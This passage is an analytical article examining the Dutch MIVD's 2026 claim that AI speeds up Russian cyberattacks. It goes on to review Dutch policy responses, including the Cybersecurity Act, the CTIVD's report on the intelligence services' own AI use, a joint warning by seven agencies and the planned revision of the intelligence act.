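The MIVD's interests are more likely to affect which findings it chooses to publish. One of its stated aims is to raise awareness, and a finding that Russian hackers hardly benefited from AI would do little to further that. Readers of a public report cannot know how many such findings the service left out.

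### Other explanations for the pace

The MIVD presents automation as only one reason for the high pace. Several other reasons are plausible, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

| Explanation | Public support | Pattern if it were the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| More groups | MIVD reports a growing number | More attacks in total, but no increase per group |
| Ordinary scripts | Dutch and Microsoft findings on LAUNDRY BEAR | The same steps at machine speed for every victim, without an AI model |
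| Hired helpers and bought access | Recruited agents; stolen login data for sale | More scouting by outsiders and more break-ins with bought passwords |
| Better detection | Plausible, but not measured | Figures for earlier years also rise as investigators find old attacks |
| AI | APT28's LAMEHUG, though without a measured gain in speed | The same group gets faster, or handles more targets, after it starts using AI |

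Ordinary scripts are the strongest alternative to AI as an explanation, because they can account for how quickly a single group works. The AIVD writes that automation increasingly lets attackers search systematically for flaws or attack several targets at once, and that AI considerably speeds up the development of new tools and methods. A script may therefore do the fast work during an attack, while AI shortens the time needed to write it. In that case, AI would mainly affect how often hackers change their tools, and would hardly affect how fast they copy a mailbox.

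The MIVD does not specify whether "high pace" describes each group or all of them together. A larger number of groups could raise the combined pace, but it would not explain why LAUNDRY BEAR is fast. The hacktivist DDoS campaigns recorded in *Cybersecuritybeeld Nederland 2025* add to the number of attacks even if the Russian intelligence services' hackers work no faster than before.

Russia also relies more on outsiders, including criminals and people who offer their services, as the AIVD wrote in its report on 2024. Several helpers can scout several targets at once, but someone has to recruit, instruct and pay them, so they are a better explanation for a larger number of operations than for a fast break-in. Buying a stolen password saves time more directly, because the hackers don't have to deceive its owner.

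All of these explanations could be true together, and none of them contradicts the MIVD.

### When other services agree

The AIVD's annual report contains almost the same sentences as the MIVD's on growing capabilities, pace, automation and AI. It attributes the observation to "the AIVD and MIVD", while the MIVD's report names only the MIVD, so the two reports contain a single joint judgement. The services often write together, and 117 of the 319 intelligence reports that the AIVD issued in 2024 were joint. The AIVD also contributes to the national coordinator's annual cybersecurity assessment, so agreement between that assessment and the MIVD would not be fully independent either.

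For example, suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and two services each judge such claims correctly 80% of the time. If both independently conclude that the claim is true, the probability that it is true is about 94%, compared with 80% if the second service only repeats the first.

The MIVD and the AIVD do not agree on everything. The MIVD wrote that the minor who mapped embassy networks in The Hague had done so for a "self-declared pro-Russian hacktivist" group, while the AIVD called it a hacker group with Russian state support. The MIVD reported a cautious rise in preparations for sabotage, while the AIVD reported a rise in sabotage or preparations for it. Only the MIVD wrote, in its overview of Russian hackers, that the number of groups was growing. Because the two services differ on these points, their near-identical wording on AI looks like a text that both had approved.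 Analysts at both services may have caught errors in it, but if they relied on the same intelligence, a flaw in that intelligence would have misled both.

In a note to the interior minister, the AIVD (2026) wrote that the February publication on the Russian threat arose from the services' independent performance of their tasks, and that they had written it together. Being independent of their ministers would not make the services independent of each other.

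The AIVD more than doubled its contributions to the European Union's joint intelligence analysis in 2025, and it describes its exchanges with foreign services as give and take. An EU assessment that agreed with the Dutch services might therefore be based partly on their own information.

Blaise Metreweli, the head of the British foreign intelligence service MI6, also warned about Russia and AI in a speech in Doha. Nieuws.nl's *MI6 waarschuwt voor AI en Russische operaties in Europa* (2026) reported on 5 December that she said Russia was frustrated by the course of the war and was stepping up its activities across Europe, with a much larger budget for disinformation. She warned that AI could speed up the development of chemical, biological or autonomous weapons. The article does not connect AI with Russian cyberattacks, so it supports the MIVD's wider account of Russia but not its remark about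 AI.

In a speech a year earlier, covered in AP's *Britain’s MI6 spy chief says Putin is dragging out peace talks* (2025), Metreweli had accused Moscow of sponsoring cyberattacks and described the world as "between peace and war". Two months later, the Dutch services used the same phrase as the title of their joint publication, which may be a coincidence. The details of the Dutch services' cooperation with foreign partners are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the evidence they share.

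### Russia's denials

Russia denied the 2018 accusation, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called the officers' visit to The Hague a routine trip. Russia does not seem to have responded specifically to the MIVD's remark about AI. A general denial would not help much in judging the remark, because Russia would probably issue one whether the remark was true or false. A detailed rebuttal would be more useful, but the MIVD gave no details to rebut.

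Western governments' denials need checking too. Nieuws.nl reports a dispute over a supposed transcript of a call between the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Russia is angry about its contents, while Britain and France call it fake. An original recording or evidence of forgery would be more convincing than either side's statement.

### Data that would confirm or refute the claim

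LAMEHUG already confirms the weakest version of the claim, that Russian hackers automate some of their work with AI. To confirm that AI contributes to their pace, the MIVD would need to publish measurements for the same group before and after it started using AI. These could include the number of organisations the group attacks each month, the time from first login to data theft, and the number of people involved. The MIVD would also need evidence that the group used AI in those operations.

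The MIVD could protect its sources by setting the first year's measurement at 100 and publishing only the change, without naming groups or victims. A rise to 300 with the same number of hackers would support the claim, especially if similar groups without AI had stayed near 100. If those groups had sped up just as much, something other than AI would be the more likely cause.

Data could also weaken the MIVD's claim. They might show that Russian groups were just as fast in 2021, before capable language models were widely available, or that hackers lose the time they save on writing code by having to check it. But even a small gain in speed would make the claim true, so an estimate of the gain's size would be more useful than another statement that it exists.

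If even an index is too sensitive, the MIVD could state how confident it is and whether it saw the hackers use AI, heard about it from a partner or inferred it from their speed. The Netherlands Court of Audit could also compare a sample of the services' public judgements with the secret files and publish only how many the evidence supported.

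## What has the Netherlands done about AI-assisted attacks since April 2026?

Elsewhere in its annual report, the MIVD concluded from the attacks on Citrix NetScaler in the summer of 2025 that many Dutch central government organisations had inadequate security measures.

The MIVD based this judgement on how the organisations handled the incidents, not on the break-ins themselves. That is fair, because a zero-day has no patch yet, but an organisation can still notice the intruder, disconnect the affected system and find out what is missing. The MIVD considers such attacks a threat to national security, partly because the clean-up can disrupt an organisation's work. It also thinks repeated failures could damage citizens' trust in the government. It does not say how many organisations fell short or exactly how, and it does not link the attacks to Russia or AI.

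The MIVD investigated more attacks on phones in 2025 than before. It suggests that attackers may prefer phones because users are less aware of the risks and organisations monitor phones less closely than computers and servers.

### The minister's answers in June

In June 2026, members of the CDA party asked how the MIVD's plan to disrupt and expose more cyber operations fitted with the poor state of government security. They also asked how the government would make sure that warnings led to better protection. In answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the defence minister, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, pointed to the advisory on Signal and WhatsApp and to general guidance from the cybersecurity centre, NCSC-NL. She did not say how the organisations with inadequate security would improve it, or by when.

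When D66 asked about hijacked chat accounts, it was told that all central government staff must take a basic course in digital resilience, and that a code of conduct updated in October 2025 allows them to use messaging apps only for informal contact. If staff follow the code, a hacker who takes over an account will find little of value in it, whether a person or AI wrote the message that deceived the owner.

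The CDA members also asked what the MIVD was doing about attacks that AI had made faster and more advanced. The minister described three lines of action:

- The defence organisation protects its own systems under its Cyber Strategy of 2025.
- It is working on ways to hinder opponents' AI, which it calls "counter-AI", partly with research partners.
- It gathers intelligence on the AI capabilities of states with offensive cyber programmes, so that it can take countermeasures in time.

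The minister gave no example of counter-AI. In principle, a defender could plant false information on a server so that an attacker's AI agent reads it and wastes time on it. This might work well against an agent that attacks many targets unattended, because no person would be there to notice the mistake. Nobody outside the ministry can tell whether it has anything like this. She also gave no budget, deadline or target for any of the three lines.

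They also apply only to the defence organisation, so they do little directly for a hospital or a water company. For the rest of society, the minister referred to the Mythos answers and said defenders can use AI to detect unusual network traffic, check systems automatically and respond to incidents, all faster and on a larger scale than before. She presented these as general possibilities and named no government programme to introduce them.

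### The MIVD's own use of AI

The MIVD already uses AI to recognise patterns, decide what to look at first, translate, process documents and search large amounts of data. The minister told parliament that AI is always an aid and never replaces human judgement. She acknowledged that models become outdated, that people can misinterpret their output and that staff need constant training. She said the MIVD continuously monitors and evaluates its models to limit these risks.

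On 21 September 2026, the services' oversight body, CTIVD, published report 86, an exploratory study of AI and automated data analysis at both services. According to CTIVD's *Gebruik van AI neemt toe, beheersing en grip blijven achter* (2026), the services were developing and using AI faster than they were putting rules and safeguards in place or teaching staff how AI works.

Blik op Nieuws' *CTIVD* adds that the services had no central control or overview of how they developed and managed these systems. The CTIVD had warned in 2020 that the services were struggling to turn law and policy into daily practice, and six years later it found they still had not done so sufficiently.

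The services build most of their AI applications themselves, or buy a system and largely adapt it to their own work. According to Nieuws.nl's *CTIVD*, the rules differed between departments and were sometimes unclear, and not every employee knew which systems used AI. The services therefore relied heavily on the people who ran the systems. The CTIVD considered these people capable but saw this reliance as a vulnerability.

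The CTIVD's findings weaken the minister's assurance, because a service without a complete overview of its AI systems cannot easily show that someone is evaluating all of them. The published summary does not report any case in which an AI error misled the MIVD. Joop's *Inlichtingendiensten AIVD en MIVD gebruiken ongecontroleerde AI*, a critical piece on a Dutch opinion site, quotes the broadcaster NOS on two consequences: AI systems can be unreliable if staff use them wrongly, and the CTIVD has more trouble checking whether the services follow the rules.

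The interior and defence ministers sent the report to parliament the same day, with AIVD and MIVD's *Beleidsreactie van de CTIVD op rapport nr. 86* (2026). The CTIVD did not announce a deadline for the improvements. It planned to discuss with the services a timetable and how they would report their progress.

### The Cybersecurity Act

The measure with the widest reach is the Cybersecurity Act (Cyberbeveiligingswet), which took effect on 15 August 2026 and puts the European Union's NIS2 directive into Dutch law. The directive mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health care, drinking water and digital infrastructure, as well as public administration. The act divides them into "essential" and "important" entities. Both have a duty of care, meaning they must take suitable measures to protect their networks and information systems.

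The directive does not apply to public bodies that work mainly in defence, national security or law enforcement, including prosecution. The EU therefore did not require the Netherlands to impose these duties on the Public Prosecution Service, the only Citrix victim that the MIVD names.

The Dutch government addressed the problem of ignored warnings in Article 17 of the Cybersecurity Decree, which contains detailed rules under the act. If an essential or important entity receives a targeted warning, security advice or threat information about its systems, it must assess whether it needs to change its security measures, and it must record the outcome. The warning may come from the sector's supervisor, a computer security incident response team (which helps organisations deal with attacks) or another government body. It will usually go to the organisation's IT contact. A general appeal to all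 organisations would probably not trigger the duty.

For example, NCSC-NL might tell an energy company that hackers are exploiting a flaw in its firewall. The company would not have to follow the advice automatically. It could decide that no further action was necessary because it had already disconnected the firewall, but it would have to write this down.

The ministers responsible for each sector enforce the act and appoint the officials or agencies that do the inspections. The defence minister argued that these supervisors know their sector and have the necessary expertise. They can start with informal pressure, but can also demand information, give a binding instruction or impose a fine. The supervisors who oversee the government itself answer to a member of that government, which may affect how strict they are with ministries.

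D66 members asked how the government would prevent Article 17 from becoming mainly an administrative duty that did not demonstrably reduce risk, and whether it would use information about ignored warnings to make future advice more practical. The minister explained the duty and its enforcement at length but answered neither question.

### The joint statement of September

On 24 September 2026, seven Dutch bodies published a three-page statement titled "AI is accelerating the threat". The signatories were the MIVD, the AIVD, the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV), NCSC-NL, the police, the Public Prosecution Service and CIO Rijk, which oversees central government IT. They addressed it to the people who run companies, public bodies and other organisations.

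According to NCSC-NL, the signatories think that AI makes cyberattacks possible for more people and finds and exploits vulnerabilities ever faster. Attackers mainly use it to automate, speed up or streamline techniques they already have. The attacks can become more advanced and stay unnoticed for longer. Nieuws.nl's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor gemak cyberaanvallen met AI* (2026) quotes the signatories as writing that AI also magnifies long-standing weaknesses. *Siber tehditler boyut değiştiriyor*, in the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet, adds that they expect attackers to personalise disinformation on a large scale.

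The signatories stressed that attackers can already use existing models that are easy to get, so they do not need the most advanced ones. This fits the public evidence that APT28 used an open-weight model in Ukraine in 2025. The signatories did not name any models. The news agency added the examples that appear in Nieuws.nl (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini).

Esther van Beurden, the deputy head of the NCTV, was more cautious about ordinary models. In NPO Radio 1's *Veiligheidsdiensten waarschuwen voor cyberaanvallen door AI*, she said that the more sophisticated hacks now within criminals' reach were not yet possible with models such as ChatGPT but soon would be. This does not necessarily contradict the statement, because a model can write a good phishing message without being able to run an advanced break-in. But Anthropic had reported ten months earlier that hackers used Claude, a publicly available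 model, for most of the work in an espionage campaign, so she probably put the danger too far in the future.

The signatories asked executives to do three things:

- **Get the basics in order.** Organisations should install updates, replace old systems that no longer receive them, expose fewer systems to attack and monitor their networks closely. They should also prepare for the possibility that an attacker gets in anyway. The signatories called it "indefensible" if an attack succeeds because someone installed an update late or not at all.
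- **Ask whether the current level of security is still appropriate.** Measures that were good enough against slower attackers may no longer be.
- **Take signs of AI-related threats seriously.** Executives should keep up with developments and give their experts the money and freedom to respond.

They also advised organisations to invest in awareness and behaviour change, and to report incidents to the police. They consider cultural change the most important step, because cybersecurity is a matter for the whole organisation and not only for IT staff.

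Most of this advice would have been equally good five years earlier, and it still applies because AI-assisted hackers mostly exploit the same weaknesses as other hackers. The statement is therefore useful mainly if it persuades executives who ignored the advice before. Van Beurden said that the gap between the threat and the country's resilience had been widening for years and that defenders were already "3-0 behind" before AI.

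The signatories were partly warning about the future. Marc Kuipers, the head of the NCTV, said they did not want to wait until they saw the consequences on a large scale. But Van Beurden said that criminals and states such as China and Russia were already carrying out attacks much faster than her organisation had expected. She did not say how much faster, or whether she had seen this in Russian attacks in particular.

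The statement is far broader than the MIVD's passage of April:

| Subject | MIVD, April 2026 | Seven bodies, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Russian cyber actors | Malicious actors in general |
| What AI does | Helps automate part of the attacks | Accelerates and enlarges the threat |
| Effect | Part of the reason for a high pace | More, larger and more complex attacks |
| Time | What Russian hackers can do now | The present and the future |
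| Models needed | Not discussed | Existing, accessible models are enough |
| Advice | None in the passage | Three actions for executives |

In June the defence minister had already said that AI could let attackers work faster and on a larger scale. The September wording is stronger, but the official English summary contains no figures or cases to explain why. The tone may differ from the MIVD's largely because the MIVD was reporting to parliament on its work in 2025, while the seven bodies wanted executives to act.

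The NCTV repeated the warning on 6 November. It said hackers were using AI to make their attacks faster, larger and more efficient, and Kuipers again told executives to get their protection in order quickly, according to Nieuws.nl's *NCTV waarschuwt* (2026).

### The revision of the intelligence act

The government also wants to change how the MIVD and AIVD may investigate hackers. The law that governs the two services, the Wiv 2017, is organised around the methods they use, such as taps and hacking. The minister thinks this approach no longer works well against countries like Russia and China, which use their whole government, and sometimes companies and private citizens, to reach their goals.

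The new act would put investigations into actors that pose a heightened and persistent threat under a separate regime with its own safeguards. The minister gives Russia and China as examples. Because such countries regularly act as opponents of the Netherlands, the services would meet the tests of necessity and proportionality sooner when investigating them. The revision would build on the temporary act of 2024, which already lets the services follow hackers from one server to the next with less delay.

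The plan also includes measures that have little to do with AI. The MIVD would be allowed to give the armed forces raw data, if necessary in bulk, and both services would get emergency provisions for a major conflict. A proposed legal basis for working with companies could be more useful against hackers, since companies own many of the networks that hackers attack or pass through.

The TIB, which reviews permissions in advance, and the CTIVD would merge into a single oversight body, the College van Toetsing en Toezicht (CTT). Earlier evaluations had found that the division of work between the two was unclear, that fixed advance checks did not suit fast-moving operations, and that both bodies were so small that their continuity was at risk. The CTT would keep separate divisions for reviewing permissions and for later oversight.

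The oversight division could issue binding rulings only where an operation might seriously infringe citizens' rights and the review division could not effectively check it beforehand. The minister called this an exception and a last resort. The services could appeal to the Council of State. The government also wants to give the services' internal compliance and audit staff a legal basis.

Critics doubt that the services can be trusted with more leeway. In the summer of 2026 the CTIVD reported on their bulk datasets, which can contain millions of lines of personal data. According to Security.NL's *Bits of Freedom*, the CTIVD found that groups of employees had unlawful access to such data and that the services had repeatedly kept large amounts of it too long. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, noted that similar problems had emerged in 2020 and argued that only binding oversight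 would properly show citizens and politicians what the services do. Its director, Evelyn Austin, said in a press release published by Sargasso as *AIVD en MIVD houden zich nog steeds niet aan de regels* that the services kept asking for more power while showing that they could not handle the power they had.

Bits of Freedom also thought the services appeared to be training their own AI on citizens' data, some of it apparently bought after leaks, and said they were not allowed to do this. This is the organisation's reading of the CTIVD's report, and it is less firmly established than the unlawful access. In a letter to parliament of 1 July, AIVD and MIVD (2026) promised more extensive internal logging and described an application that would automatically tie access to data to the duration of the permission, so that staff could no longer open a dataset after their permission had expired.

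The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The minister argues that the services need to act faster against obvious opponents, while critics argue that the services handle data badly. These claims can both be true, and a faster procedure for breaking into a Russian hacker's server does not require looser rules for storing data about millions of uninvolved people. The details of the separate regime will therefore matter more than the principle. The services also have an interest in wider powers, which is another reason to wait for the actual text.

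The MIVD's annual report gave the first half of 2026 as the target for opening a public consultation on a draft of the new act, but in June the minister postponed it until after the summer. It is unclear whether the consultation had opened by early December 2026, when the services were still working under the Wiv 2017 and the temporary act. The new act is due to take effect by 1 July 2028. Before then, the government has to process the consultation responses and obtain the Council of State's advice, and both houses of parliament have to approve the bill.

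### Which measures address speed and scale?

The most useful part of the Dutch response to faster attacks is the joint statement's simplest advice, which is to install updates automatically or take exposed systems offline. Either step removes the weakness before an organisation has to respond to an attack, but the statement does not require organisations to take it.

Article 17 creates an obligation, but the minister did not mention a deadline for the assessment. Suppose a hospital receives a warning on Monday about a flaw in its print server, and hackers start exploiting the flaw on Friday. Hackers began exploiting the PaperCut flaws just as quickly, four days after they became known. If the hospital discusses the warning the following Tuesday and records a decision to install the update, it may have met the duty even though hackers have had four days to get in.

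On its own, the duty to record is mostly paperwork. It has more effect if supervisors read the records and act on them, because a written decision to postpone an update is easier to penalise than an unrecorded one. An executive who has to answer for that decision may also approve the next update sooner.

The duty of care is better suited to the problem of scale. A group that uses AI to attack a thousand organisations benefits from each one that has neglected basic security, and the act sets a minimum standard for many organisations at once. But it does not cover most small companies, including some that supply the organisations Russian spies are interested in.

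Staff shortages may limit the effect. In questions published by the Eerste Kamer, senators from the Party for the Animals recalled that the government had acknowledged a large shortage of cybersecurity specialists, and they expected demand to grow further. If the same few specialists have to both write assessments and repair systems, the paperwork can delay repairs. AI could relieve some of that pressure. Van Beurden called AI an opportunity that defenders must not miss, because attackers would otherwise have an enormous advantage, but she also wanted organisations to consider carefully how they use it.

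The defence ministry's intelligence on foreign AI capabilities could help organisations respond faster if it leads to earlier, more specific warnings and they act on them. The new intelligence act might let the MIVD trace hackers more quickly, but probably not before 2028. Neither measure fixes the inadequate security that the MIVD found after the Citrix attacks. To show progress on security, the government could publish how long its own organisations take to install urgent updates and to notice intruders in their networks.
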